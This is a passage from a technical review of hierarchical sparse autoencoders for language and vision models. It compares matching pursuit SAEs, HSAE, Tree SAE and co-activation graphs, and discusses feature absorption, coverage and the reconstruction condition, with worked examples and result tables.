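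Each step of matching pursuit guarantees only that the remainder is perpendicular to the direction just chosen, not to earlier ones. With directions $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ and an activation of $(3,1)$, the first step chooses $(1,0)$ and leaves $(0,1)$. The second step subtracts 0.8 times the other direction and leaves $(-0.48,0.36)$, which has a component along $(1,0)$ again. Orthogonal matching pursuit prevents this by refitting all the earlier strengths at every step. Costa and colleagues used plain matching pursuit and found that the remainders were often nearly perpendicular to all the earlier choices anyway.

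### Twenty concepts in a tree

To test the method against known answers, Costa and colleagues adapted the artificial tree of concepts that Bussmann and colleagues had used for Matryoshka SAEs. The tree had 11 top-level concepts, three of which had three children each. Each input contained exactly one top-level concept, and if that concept had children, one of them was also present 60% of the time. Costa and colleagues varied the cosine similarity between concepts on the same level from 0 to 0.9.

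Ordinary and BatchTopK SAEs showed feature absorption, with child features that pointed partly along their parents. Matryoshka SAEs avoided it in some runs, but they made siblings point away from each other when the true directions did not. MP-SAE recovered both the tree and the similarity between siblings when that similarity was 0 or 0.3. At 0.6 it recovered the similarity only partly, and at 0.9 it kept the levels of the tree separate but lost much of the similarity between siblings.

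This test was easy in two respects. The 20 concepts had 20 dimensions, so there was no superposition. MP-SAE could also keep adding features until the remainder was very small, so combining a parent and child into one feature had no benefit. A combined feature would have fitted worse, because the strengths of parent and child varied independently.

### Images and captions

Costa and colleagues also trained MP-SAEs on four image encoders (CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT), using about 1.3 million images and dictionaries with 25 times as many features as dimensions. At comparable sparsity, MP-SAE explained more variance than the other designs on all four encoders.

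The matching pursuit SAE's dictionaries contained more overlap than those of the other SAEs, but the features it used together on one input overlapped less. Similarly, in the small dictionary of dogs, "corgi" and "greyhound" have a cosine similarity of 0.6, but the two features active on a corgi have a similarity of 0. This pattern is weak evidence of a hierarchy in the image encoders, because subtracting each chosen feature's contribution discourages overlapping choices whatever the data look like.

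Another experiment used models that place images and captions in a shared space. The team trained SAEs on about 100,000 images and 500,000 captions, with five active features per input, and computed a modality score for every feature:

$$\frac{\text{average strength on images}}{\text{average strength on images}+\text{average strength on captions}}$$

Most features of the standard SAEs scored near 0 or 1, so they responded to captions or to images but not both. Many MP-SAE features scored near 0.5. The researchers suggest that the first steps remove what is specific to images or to text, after which a picture of a zebra and the words "a zebra in the savannah" can activate the same feature. A score of 0.5 is consistent with this, but a feature could be equally strong on both kinds of input without representing the same concept in both.

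### Better reconstruction and more absorption

The results on language models are less favourable. Chanin, in *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (2025), trained three MP-SAEs with about 32,000 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They reconstructed activations better than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with the same average number of active features, but showed much more absorption than either on the first-letter benchmark. They were also worse at detecting concepts from one feature or from 16, across more than 140 datasets. Two of them took about a day to train, compared with about two hours for an ordinary SAE, because every step takes as much computation as an ordinary SAE's entire encoding. Chanin described the study as informal, but Cao and Thai later found the same pattern on GPT-2 small, where MP-SAE had the best reconstruction but was significantly worse than TopK on absorption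 and splitting.

Matching pursuit easily produces absorption. Suppose "dog" is $(1,0)$ and the dictionary also has a complete "corgi" feature, $(0.71,0.71)$. On the activation $(1,1)$, "corgi" scores 1.41 and "dog" scores 1. Matching pursuit selects "corgi", and subtracting its contribution leaves nothing, so "dog" stays inactive. In an ordinary SAE, the parent's encoder has to learn a negative component along the child to get the same result. The complete feature also saves a step, just as it saves one of the active features allowed in a TopK SAE. Chanin suggests that this could explain both results, since absorption improves reconstruction for a given number of active features. A shortage of steps may not be the whole explanation, because two of the three MP-SAEs could take extra steps on difficult inputs.

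*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives further evidence that an SAE can reconstruct its input well without finding the true features. Its artificial data have 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, most of them arranged in trees. MP-SAE again explained the most variance but was poor at recovering the true features. In tests with 256 to 1,536 dimensions, reducing the number of dimensions made the true features overlap more by chance. The other SAEs then explained less variance, while MP-SAE explained more, even though its features matched the true ones less well. With so much overlap, some direction in the dictionary usually points roughly along whatever remains of the input, so subtracting it reduces the error whether or not the concept is present.

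Costa and colleagues presented MP-SAE as a way to see what an encoder that assumes conditional orthogonality would find, not as a superior design. They warned that it might suit categorical structure poorly. Their tree shows that it can recover a hierarchy under favourable conditions, but the later tests give little reason to expect it to do so in a language model.

### Which feature comes first

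Matching pursuit is not guaranteed to choose general concepts before specific ones, although *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a companion paper from Costa's team, describes it as capturing coarse structure first and adding detail later. When a parent and a child difference are perpendicular, the algorithm chooses whichever is stronger, as it did when it chose "corgi" before "dog" in the second example. In the artificial tree, the strengths of parents and children came from the same distribution, so matching pursuit would choose the child first about half the time even with a perfect dictionary.

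General features will tend to come first if they are also stronger. The companion paper's experiment on images of handwritten digits suggests that they may not be. With 1,000 features and ten steps per image, matching pursuit first chose strong features that resembled whole digits, then added pen strokes. A parent should be active at least as often as any of its children, but the strong features were active slightly less often than the weak ones. The early features were coarse in that they accounted for much of one image, but a stroke that appears in many different digits is more general than a complete zero.

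A Matryoshka loss favours general features more directly than matching pursuit does, and Chanin suggests combining the two to reduce absorption. But even if matching pursuit extracted features in a dependable order, that order would not show which feature is the parent of "corgi", just as the levels of a Matryoshka SAE do not. MP-SAE's final list of feature strengths does not record the order either.

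## Learning the tree during training

An H-SAE records which feature is the parent of which, but its designers fix the number of levels and the size of every family in advance. Two systems from 2026 instead assign parents during training. Both aim to follow an old rule from signal processing that a description may use a specific feature only if it also uses the more general features above it.

### Sparse coding on a fixed tree

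Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Sparse Hierarchical Dictionary Learning*, applied this rule to learned dictionaries. They arranged the features in a tree before training. If $\alpha_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ on an input, the rule is

$$\alpha_j\neq0\;\Rightarrow\;\alpha_k\neq0\quad\text{for every ancestor }k\text{ of }j$$

where the ancestors are the parent, the parent's parent and so on. In a longer version of the paper, *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding* (2010), they credit the rule to work on image compression and denoising from the late 1990s, and the penalty that produces it to Zhao and colleagues (2009).

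That penalty forms one group for each feature, containing the feature and all its descendants, and adds up the sizes of the groups:

$$\Omega(\boldsymbol{\alpha})=\sum_{g}w_g\,\|\boldsymbol{\alpha}_g\|$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\alpha}_g$ lists the strengths in group $g$, and $w_g$ is the group's weight. In their image experiments, Jenatton and colleagues set every weight to 1 and measured a group's size by its largest strength.

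A chain of three features, "animal", "dog" and "corgi", can describe the corgi vector $(1,1,1)$ from the earlier example in two ways. If the features represent the differences, each has a strength of 1. The largest strength in each of the three groups is then 1, so the tree penalty is 3. If the bottom feature represents the complete corgi vector, it is the only one needed, with a strength of 1.73. It belongs to all three groups, so the tree penalty is 5.20. An ordinary sparsity penalty is lower for the complete feature, at 1.73 compared with 3. The tree penalty is lower for the difference features because, once "corgi" is active, "dog" and "animal" add nothing to the penalty as long as they are no stronger.

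In one test, Jenatton and colleagues deleted pixels from small patches of photographs and filled them in using tree-structured and flat dictionaries of the same size. The tree's squared error was about 4% lower than the flat dictionary's when half of the pixels were missing, and about 9% lower when 90% were missing. Features near the root showed coarse patterns, and those near the leaves showed fine ones. Features also correlated strongly with their parents, unlike the perpendicular differences in Park and colleagues' geometry.

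A tree of 13 topics learned from 1,714 machine learning conference papers had common words such as "the" at the root and subjects such as neuroscience and optimization below it. On a separate task, sorting newsgroup posts into two categories, the tree was about as accurate as a flat dictionary, so its only advantage there was that people could read the arrangement.

The researchers still had to choose the tree's shape. For the photographs, they tried 21 balanced trees and kept whichever worked best on held-out patches. They acknowledged that their method had no elegant way to learn the shape automatically.

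### Four linked dictionaries

*From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) introduced HSAE, which differs in design from Muchane and colleagues' similarly named H-SAE. It consists of four JumpReLU SAEs with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 features. Each SAE reconstructs the whole activation by itself, with about 50 active features. A feature has at most one parent in the next smaller SAE, so the links form a set of trees.

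Training adds a term to the four ordinary SAE losses. For every parent $p$ with a set of children $C(p)$, it penalises the difference between what the parent contributes to its reconstruction and what the children together contribute to theirs:

$$\rho\,\Big\|f_p(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_p-\sum_{c\in C(p)}f_c(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_c\Big\|_2^2$$

The weight $\rho$ is only 0.01, which matters because a child that exactly copied its parent would add no detail. Suppose a corgi's activation is $(1,1)$ and "dog" contributes $(1,0)$ in the smaller dictionary. The larger dictionary has to rebuild both coordinates without the smaller one's help. If its "corgi" feature contributes $(1,y)$, the reconstruction error and the new term add up to

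$$(1-y)^2+0.01\,y^2$$

which is lowest at $y\approx0.99$. The child therefore keeps almost everything that distinguishes it from the parent. If "dog" were silent, the squared difference between the two contributions would rise from about 1 to about 2, so the term also gives "dog" a small push to stay active on corgis.

In this example, "corgi" still contains its own copy of "dog". HSAE organises the duplication from feature splitting but does not remove it. Luo and colleagues chose this approach because they regard splitting as evidence of a hierarchy in the language model, not just a defect.

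Training also uses random substitution, in which each parent has a 5% chance at every step of being replaced by the sum of its children in its own dictionary's reconstruction. The reconstruction stays accurate only if parent and children are roughly interchangeable.

The links between features and their parents change every 5,000 steps. Each feature's new parent is the feature in the next smaller dictionary with the most similar encoder direction. Comparing decoder directions or activity instead worked equally well. The 20% of features whose best matches are weakest get no parent, since some concepts may not belong in any tree.

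One tree learned from Gemma-2-2B starts with a feature for references to time. This feature branches into one for daily timescales and another for longer ones. The daily branch divides into "today" and "tonight", the word "day", and parts of the day such as "morning". Another tree starts with language in general and branches into writing, reading, written material and the content of texts. As with marriage and divorce in the H-SAE, these share a topic, but reading is not a kind of language.

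### How well the HSAE links hold

For comparison, Luo and colleagues trained four separate SAEs of the same sizes and linked their features afterwards by the same similarity rule. They measured activation coverage, the share of a child's active inputs on which its parent was also active. They also predicted that a parent would be active whenever at least one of its children was, and counted the mismatches between this prediction and the parents' actual activity:

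| Activations | Coverage, HSAE | Coverage, separate SAEs | Mismatches, HSAE | Mismatches, separate SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.752 | 0.651 | 23.2 | 34.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 0.769 | 0.662 | 21.3 | 36.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.800 | 0.729 | 19.4 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 0.347 | 0.309 | 28.7 | 46.4 |

HSAE did better in every row. At layer 13 of Gemma, the reverse probability, that a given child is active when its parent is, also rose from 0.343 to 0.432. With 80 or 100 active features instead of 50, both systems had more mismatches, but HSAE still had about 41% fewer than the separate SAEs.

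However, a child feature is often active without the parent that supposedly generalises it. At layer 13, the parent was inactive on an average of 23% of the inputs that activated the child. On Qwen3-4B, the average was 65%. Some of the improvement over separate SAEs is also to be expected, because HSAE trains parents and children to make matching contributions.

The first-letter benchmark is more independent evidence, since HSAE isn't trained to do well on it. With HSAE, the absorption score fell from 0.156 to 0.078 in the dictionaries with 16,384 features, while the variance explained stayed at about 71%. The score also halved at 8,192 features, but it was slightly higher with HSAE in the smallest dictionary. The differences on the other benchmarks were small, with HSAE usually better at detecting concepts from a few features and worse at removing unwanted ones.

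To check the meaning of the links, Luo and colleagues showed a language model example texts that activated each feature in 5,000 parent–child pairs. It accepted more of the HSAE pairs than of the pairs from separate SAEs. But the researchers only asked it whether one concept was a more specific version of the other, not which one, so a link that pointed the wrong way could pass.

They also removed or changed parts of the design and counted the mismatches again at layer 13:

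| Version | Mismatches |
|---|---|
| Separate SAEs, linked afterwards | 36.1 |
| HSAE without the parent–child loss | 29.7 |
| HSAE with links fixed early in training | 24.2 |
| HSAE with a parent for every feature | 24.0 |
| HSAE with at most two children per parent | 22.8 |
| HSAE without random substitution | 22.2 |
| Full HSAE | 21.3 |

The parent–child loss accounts for most of the gain. Substitution alone reduces the mismatches from 36.1 to 29.7, but it adds little when combined with the loss. Continuing to revise the links reduces the mismatches by about three. Leaving out the worst-matched features reduces them by nearly as much, though part of that reduction may come from excluding the most doubtful links from the count.

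### High coverage between unrelated features

HSAE's main measures describe when features are active together. Cao and Thai argue that co-activation is not enough to establish a hierarchy, even when coverage is perfect.

Earlier work found parents with a measure related to coverage, masked cosine similarity, which compares two features' strengths only on tokens where one of them is active. Suppose a parent is active on 100 tokens and its child on 10 of them, both always with strength 1. Their ordinary cosine similarity is $10/\sqrt{100\times10}=0.32$. The similarity is 1 when computed only on the child's 10 tokens. Bricken and colleagues computed the similarity separately on each feature's tokens and kept the larger value, which doesn't indicate which feature is the parent.

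Bussmann and colleagues used only the proposed child's tokens, which makes the measure directional. They also multiplied the measure by the ratio of the two features' maximum strengths, hoping to give less weight to links involving barely active features, and required a result of at least 0.6.

Cao and Thai tested several versions and found that the best one ignored the strengths altogether, recording each feature as 1 when active and 0 when silent. If the child is active on $n_c$ tokens and the parent on $n_{pc}$ of those, the similarity becomes

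$$\frac{n_{pc}}{\sqrt{n_{pc}}\sqrt{n_c}}=\sqrt{\frac{n_{pc}}{n_c}}$$

This is the square root of activation coverage, so it ranks candidate parents in the same order and has the same weaknesses. The version that used both the strengths and the ratio of maximums performed worst.

One example is feature 1343, which responds mainly to expressions of time such as "today", "morning" and weekdays. Three other features have perfect coverage with it. Two respond to more specific cases, including "Monday", and the third responds to "Republican" and "Democrat". The third has perfect coverage because feature 1343 is also faintly active on those political words, and coverage counts any strength above zero.

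Dense features cause a different kind of false match. Feature 3098 was active on about 20% of tokens, and Cao and Thai could find no meaning in the words that activated it. Its direction was close to the one along which the activations vary most. Many features with clear meanings had perfect coverage with it, although they had nothing in common with it or with one another. Peng and colleagues excluded parents active on more than a fifth of the texts, but that filter would barely exclude such a feature, if at all.

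Both examples come from Cao and Thai's own design, which forces every child to have perfect coverage with its assigned parent, but they found the same problem in a Matryoshka SAE, where a pair with coverage above 0.98 had unrelated meanings. Coverage is still informative, because in ordinary TopK SAEs, pairs with higher coverage were more likely to pass the additional test they propose.

### The reconstruction condition

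That test uses the directions of the features. Let $\mathbf{d}_c^*$ be the true direction of the child's concept, and let $\mathbf{d}_p$ and $\mathbf{d}_c$ be the decoder directions of parent and child, all of unit length. The reconstruction score is

$$S(p,c)=\min\big(\mathbf{d}_c^*\cdot\mathbf{d}_c,\ \mathbf{d}_c^*\cdot\mathbf{d}_p\big)$$

A high score requires both features to help rebuild the child's concept. For example, suppose the direction for corgis is $(0.71,0.71,0)$, the proposed parent is a "dog" feature at $(1,0,0)$, and a second feature at $(0,1,0)$ represents how corgis differ from other dogs. The corgi direction has a dot product of 0.71 with each feature, so the score is 0.71. If the proposed parent were instead a "time" feature at $(0,0,1)$, its dot product with the corgi direction would be 0, and so would the score.

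Nobody knows the true direction in a real model, so Cao and Thai estimate it with a linear probe that separates the tokens on which the child is active from all others. The child's own encoder direction would be easier to obtain, but they show that training tends to make it perpendicular to the parent's decoder direction, even for a correct pair. The probe is trained on the SAE feature's activity rather than independent labels, so if the "corgi" feature fails to activate on some corgis, those corgis are mislabeled in the probe's training data.

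In the "time" example, the two genuine children scored high and the political feature scored much lower. The dense feature also had little in common with the concepts it covered.

The reconstruction condition is not enough by itself either. The direction for "Monday" was closer to feature 4002 than to the "time" feature. Feature 4002 responds to prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly", so it matches part of the word "Monday" but does not include the concept. Coverage can rule it out as a parent if it does not activate on other forms of the concept.

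The two conditions also complement each other in detecting absorption. If the "corgi" feature had absorbed "dog", its direction would be $(0.71,0.71,0)$, and its score with "dog" would still be 0.71. The coverage condition would reveal the problem, because "dog" would not activate on corgis.

### One dictionary with gates

Cao and Thai's Tree SAE places all its features in one dictionary, divided into two or four levels. Each feature has either no parent or one parent from any earlier level. A gate keeps the feature silent unless its parent is active:

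$$f_c^*(\mathbf{x})=\begin{cases}f_c(\mathbf{x})&\text{if }c\text{ has no parent or }f_p^*(\mathbf{x})>0\\[2pt]0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $f_c$ is the strength before the gate and $f_c^*$ is the strength after it. The gate applies at every level, so a grandchild can be active only if both its parent and its grandparent are active. A Tree SAE directly enforces the rule that Jenatton and colleagues encouraged with a penalty.

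The main part of the training loss is a Matryoshka loss in which each reconstruction adds the features of one more level. Cao and Thai derive why this should favour related pairs. They consider a parent and child that are both active on one child concept. Let $S_p$ and $S_c$ measure how closely the two features' directions match the concept. If the features are perpendicular to each other and have the best possible strengths, the ordinary loss is $1-S_p^2-S_c^2$ and the loss with two levels is $2-2S_p^2-S_c^2$. Three possible solutions then compare as follows:

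| $S_p$ | $S_c$ | Ordinary loss | Two-level loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike the ordinary loss, the two-level loss distinguishes an unrelated parent (first row) from a related one (second row). But as Cao and Thai note, it is lowest when the parent comes to represent the child's concept. This is an extreme form of the hedging that affects Matryoshka SAEs. The derivation considers only one child, and a parent with several different children cannot match them all.

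### Finding parents for dead features

Because of the gates, a feature whose parent is rarely active is rarely active too, so training hardly changes it. Tree SAE therefore periodically moves dead features, which never activate, to new parents.

To decide which parent each child should go to, Cao and Thai give each parent a capacity $C_p$, the total training loss on inputs where it is active. The capacity is high if the parent is active often or if the SAE reconstructs its inputs poorly. If a parent has $k_p$ children, each child's payoff is $C_p/k_p$. An algorithm makes the smallest payoff as large as possible by assigning children one at a time, each to the parent whose payoff per child would be highest after the addition.

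Suppose three parents have capacities of 12, 5 and 2, and five children need parents. The first parent gets four children with a payoff of 3 each, the second gets one with a payoff of 5, and the third gets none. Any other division would give at least one child a payoff below 3.

Training recalculates these targets after 3,000 steps and then at longer intervals. It moves only children that have been inactive for more than 10 million tokens, and only to parents that are active at least once per 50,000 tokens. Halfway through training, all remaining dead features lose their parents and can then activate on any input.

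Tree SAE assigns a dead feature to a parent that has room, regardless of what the parent represents, and relies on later training to give the new child a suitable meaning. HSAE instead links features that already resemble each other. In Tree SAE, an unsuitable pair can last if the child learns to represent something unrelated to the parent. The gate opens at any positive parent activation, so the parent needs to be only weakly active on those inputs. This may be why a feature for time has political words below it, although Cao and Thai did not trace the cause.

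### Results on GPT-2 small

Cao and Thai compared Tree SAE with TopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs on layer 5 of GPT-2 small. All four had about 24,000 features. The Tree, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs had between 32 and 80 active features per token, and the Matryoshka and Tree SAEs also had nearly the same number at each level.

The main test used 100 parents sampled from the more active half of each dictionary. Candidate children came from masked cosine similarity in every SAE and, in Tree SAE, also from the recorded links. A parent-child pair passed if both features were among the dictionary's five best matches to the probe for the child's concept. Tree SAE had a substantially higher pass rate than the other designs.

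Tree SAE's recorded links passed only slightly more often than pairs that masked cosine similarity found in the same dictionary. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the features Tree SAE learns rather than from its record of their parents. The comparison also tests designs against the two conditions that Cao and Thai built Tree SAE to meet, rather than against a labelled hierarchy such as WordNet.

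On established measures, Tree SAE was about as good as the Matryoshka SAE:

| Measure | Tree SAE compared with Matryoshka | Tree SAE compared with TopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption and splitting | similar | better |
| Similarity between feature directions | slightly worse | better |
| Reconstruction | better | better |
| Interpretability | similar | similar or slightly better |

Matching pursuit, which had the most absorption, also had the least interpretable features. Tree SAE had less absorption and splitting than Matryoshka in dictionaries of about 6,000 features, but the two were roughly equal with about 49,000 features.

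Siblings in a Tree SAE were active together less than 3% of the time, so they mostly covered different cases of the parent, as features for different breeds should under a parent feature for dogs. But low overlap alone doesn't show that the children are kinds of the parent, since unrelated features would also rarely overlap.

The Tree SAE's advantage in reconstruction may come partly from a difference in training. For the main experiments, Cao and Thai applied the usual extra loss against dead features only to the first level of the Tree SAE, because this improved reconstruction, although it also left more features dead. For the other TopK-based designs, the loss covered the whole dictionary.

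That choice also explains two results that seem to conflict. In a separate run with the extra loss at every level, moving dead features to new parents left almost none dead, compared with 8% at the third level without the moves. Yet Cao and Thai list Tree SAE's many dead features as a limitation. They doubt that a better way of assigning parents would solve this, and suggest softer gates that do not silence a child completely.

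### Separate levels and strict gates

For a corgi with activation $(1,1)$, HSAE ideally gives several complete descriptions, as "dog" in a small dictionary and "corgi" in a larger one. Tree SAE gives one description, which combines "dog" with a feature for what distinguishes corgis. This is closer to Park and colleagues' recommendation and stores the shared part once. Each HSAE dictionary reconstructs the whole activation, so a user can choose one level of detail and work with that dictionary alone.

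The designs also differ when a parent feature misses a case. In HSAE, "corgi" can be active when "dog" wrongly stays inactive, so the error is visible. In a Tree SAE, the gate turns off "corgi" as well, so perfect coverage can mean either that the parent detects every corgi or that the child misses the same corgis as the parent. A complete "corgi" feature with no parent could still absorb "dog" and turn off every feature below "dog" in the tree.

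Tree SAE allows more flexible depth because a parent can come from any earlier level and branches can differ in length. HSAE links only neighbouring dictionaries, and Luo and colleagues name the fixed number of levels as a limitation. Training their four dictionaries took about six hours, which they describe as a modest increase over training the SAEs separately. Training a Tree SAE took less than three GPU-hours, but for a much smaller language model. Cao and Thai did not include HSAE in their comparison. The two teams also used different models and tests, so their scores do not show which design finds better hierarchies.

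Neither design allows a feature to have two parents, although Grandien and colleagues argue that a hierarchy of general and specific concepts should permit this. In a Tree SAE, the choice of parent also affects when the feature can be active, because only that parent controls its gate.

Cao and Thai acknowledge that some linked pairs in their trees still fail the reconstruction condition, and suggest building the condition into training more directly. Even a pair that passes both tests isn't necessarily a kind and its subkind. For example, the features for jazz and John Coltrane, which Peng and colleagues' method linked, might pass both.

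## Testing whether learned hierarchies are meaningful

The HSAE and Tree SAE papers judged their links mainly by measures close to what training had encouraged. Grandien and colleagues instead first defined what a good hierarchy of concepts should look like. They then turned each requirement into a score and applied the scores to six kinds of SAE trained on images.

Some scores for learned hierarchies don't need a labelled hierarchy. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* does use one, comparing what vision models represent with the ImageNet taxonomy, a standard tree of object categories. This comparison gives clear results, but only for the categories in the taxonomy, and an SAE may learn many others.

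### Seven requirements

Grandien and colleagues explain their requirements with a parent concept, "tennis", and children such as "tennis racket" and "tennis serve". A child only has to be more specific than its parent and fall within the parent's scope. This relation is looser than subsumption, since a racket is not a kind of tennis.

| Level | Requirement | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Single concepts | Interpretability | A person can recognise what each feature represents |
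| Graph structure | Hierarchical abstractness | "Tennis" is more general than "tennis racket" |
| Graph structure | Sibling similarity | The children of "tennis" have tennis in common |
| Co-activation | Activation implication | When "tennis racket" is active, "tennis" is too |
| Co-activation | Activation dominance | "Tennis" is usually at least as strong as "tennis serve" |
| Co-activation | Frequent refinement | When "tennis" is active, one of its children often is too |
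| Co-activation | Conditional correlation | "Tennis" is stronger when its active children are stronger |

For single concepts, the researchers use an existing measure called the monosemanticity score. It is the average similarity between pairs of images, with more weight on pairs that both activate the feature strongly:

$$s_m(f)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\tilde a_f(x_i)\,\tilde a_f(x_j)\,\mathrm{sim}(e_i,e_j)}{\sum_{i,j}\tilde a_f(x_i)\,\tilde a_f(x_j)}$$

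Here $e_i$ is the image encoder's vector for image $x_i$, sim is cosine similarity, and $\tilde a_f$ is the strength of feature $f$ rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

The same score also measures how specific a feature is. A link from parent $p$ to child $c$ passes the hierarchical abstractness test if $s_m(p)<s_m(c)$, so random links would pass half the time. To measure sibling similarity, the researchers average the vectors of the 20 images that activate each child most, then compare the averages.

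The four co-activation scores use only the features' strengths. If $a_f$ is the strength of feature $f$, and "active" means a strength above zero, then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{implication}&=P(p\text{ active}\mid c\text{ active})\\
\text{dominance}&=P(a_p\geq a_c\mid p\text{ and }c\text{ active})\\
\text{refinement}&=P(\text{some child active}\mid p\text{ active})\\
\text{correlation}&=\rho\big(a_p,\ \max_c a_c\big)\text{ on inputs with an active child}
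\end{aligned}$$

where $\rho$ is Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the values. The implication score is the same as activation coverage, which can be perfect for unrelated features, as Cao and Thai showed. The other requirements can catch some of those false matches.

### One pair in three versions

Suppose "tennis racket" is active on five images and is the only child of "tennis". The table gives invented strengths for the racket feature and for three versions of its parent:

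| Feature | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Implication | Dominance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis racket | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | | | |
| Tennis, version A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tennis, version B | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | −1 |
| Tennis, version C | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

Version A meets all three requirements. Version B is active on every image with a racket, so its implication score is perfect, but its activation falls as the racket feature's activation rises, and is the lower of the two on images 4 and 5. Version C is inactive on image 5, which is ordinary feature absorption. Its dominance score is still perfect because that score excludes images where the parent is inactive.

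Refinement also depends on images without rackets. If version A is active on 20 images in total, its refinement score is 5/20, or 0.25. Grandien and colleagues don't expect this score to reach 1, because an image of an empty tennis court may match none of the learned children.

### Building a graph after training

Of the six designs, only H-SAE records which feature is the parent of which. For the others, Grandien and colleagues built the links afterwards with a method that Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, developed for a vision model of their own. CFM breaks CLIP's vectors into 8,192 named concepts using a Matryoshka SAE. It links two concepts according to how often they are active together:

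$$C_{pc}=\frac{\sum_{x:\,p,c\text{ active}}a_c(x)}{\sum_{x:\,c\text{ active}}a_c(x)}$$

This is activation coverage with more weight on inputs where the child activates strongly. If $C_{pc}$ is at least 0.75, $p$ becomes a parent of $c$. For version C of "tennis", $C_{pc}=(1+2+3+4)/15=0.67$, so the pair gets no link.

The rule applies to each pair of concepts separately, so a concept can have several parents. In CFM, "military vehicle" comes under both "motor car" and "military service".

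Wittenmayer and colleagues apply the rule to small patches of each image. Cows often stand in fields, so counts over whole images could make "field" a parent of "cow", but a patch that shows a cow may not show a field. Using patches also reveals links between objects and their parts, such as "motor car" to "alloy wheels" to "rim". Other links are thematic, such as those from "electricity" to "solar panel" and "charging".

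Paid annotators rated the concepts in most of the links they saw as mostly or fully related. To check the links' direction, Wittenmayer and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 example images for 1,000 linked pairs. It labelled both concepts coherent in 727 pairs and identified a clear parent in 376 of those, counting a part as a child of its whole. The graph had the same direction in 300 of the 376 (80%). Co-activation therefore predicts direction fairly well when one concept is clearly the parent, but almost half of the coherent pairs had no clear parent.

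The links also helped with naming. CFM names a concept with the word whose CLIP vector is closest to the feature's direction. For a feature that responds to baked potatoes, the closest word was "Inspiron", a line of laptops. Adding the direction of its parent, "potatoes", led to the right name. We would expect this if nested training had left only the child's difference from its parent in the child's direction, as Park and colleagues recommended.

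Grandien and colleagues used a stricter cut-off of 0.9. They built the graphs from 500,000 captioned images and scored them on another 500,000. They also left out features active on fewer than 20 images, parents with hundreds of children, top-level concepts with fewer than five descendants, and links that skip a level.

The strict cut-off largely guarantees that every graph built this way has a high implication score. A pair like version B easily passes the cut-off. A pair like version C never enters the graph, so ordinary absorption shows up as missing links.

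### Six autoencoders compared

The six designs were a flat TopK SAE, two Matryoshka SAEs, an H-SAE, a matching pursuit SAE and EWG-SAE. One Matryoshka SAE nests dictionaries, as Bussmann and colleagues proposed, and the other nests the number of active features. EWG-SAE divides its features into fixed groups and penalises activity in the larger groups more heavily.

Each SAE had about 6,144 features, and the researchers kept only the 64 strongest on each input when scoring it. They used vectors from CLIP and DINOv2, and in the latest version of the study also Gemma 4's activations on images. These were the graphs for CLIP, averaged over three training runs:

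| Design | Features in graph | Links | Parents | Features below the second level | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 3,011 | 225 | 80 | 0.110 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 2,641 | 168 | 3 | 0.136 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 1,683 | 99 | 2 | 0.107 |
| Matryoshka, nested quotas | 3,341 | 6,170 | 1,372 | 1,147 | 0.112 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 5,776 | 361 | 0 | 0.115 |
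| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.061 |

The flat SAE did surprisingly well. Nothing in its training encouraged a hierarchy, yet about a third of its features fitted into the graph, with children that were mostly more specific than their parents and similar to their siblings. For both DINOv2 and Gemma 4, the share was about 14%. The flat SAE was weak on co-activation, since parents were often active without any of their children, and the activation strengths of parents and children were poorly related.

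Most of the graphs have little below their second level, but many of their features have more than one parent. Features with at least one parent have an average of 1.5 parents in the TopK graph and 2.1 in the graph for the Matryoshka SAE with nested quotas. A tree allows only one parent per feature, so turning these graphs into trees would mean dropping about a third of the TopK links and about half of the Matryoshka links.

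EWG-SAE was no better than the flat SAE and often slightly worse. Both Matryoshka designs improved co-activation. However, the one with nested dictionaries learned mostly general features, and its parents and children did not clearly differ in specificity. This may be because its smallest level had only 96 features, compared with 2,048 in Bussmann and colleagues' main language experiment, and such narrow levels are prone to hedging.

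The version with nested quotas had the best co-activation of the designs without built-in links, and the only deep graph. This is surprising in one respect, because its loss does not favour general features. But its training quotas ranged from 64 to all 6,144 features, so an active parent seldom had to compete with its children for a place in the quota. Peng and colleagues found a similar benefit from a looser quota in flat dictionaries of text embeddings.

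Some of the extra depth may consist of near-duplicate features. For about 1,700 of this SAE's features on CLIP, more than half of the images that activated either the feature or its closest sibling activated both. This fraction averaged 0.07 on the top level and 0.49 on the second. Parents at deeper levels were active with their children more often but differed less from them in specificity, a pattern that duplicate features would also produce.

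### Children without a theme

The H-SAE's design guaranteed high scores for implication and refinement, but its abstractness score was close to zero, meaning almost none of its children were more specific than their parents.

Grandien and colleagues attribute the result to incoherent children, rather than to the H-SAE having learned general concepts below specific ones. A feature that activates on unrelated images has a low monosemanticity score, just as a very general feature does. One parent responded to scenes of nature and pollution, and another to kitchens and living rooms. The children shown under them had no clear connection to either theme, and the images that most activated some of these children had nothing obvious in common.

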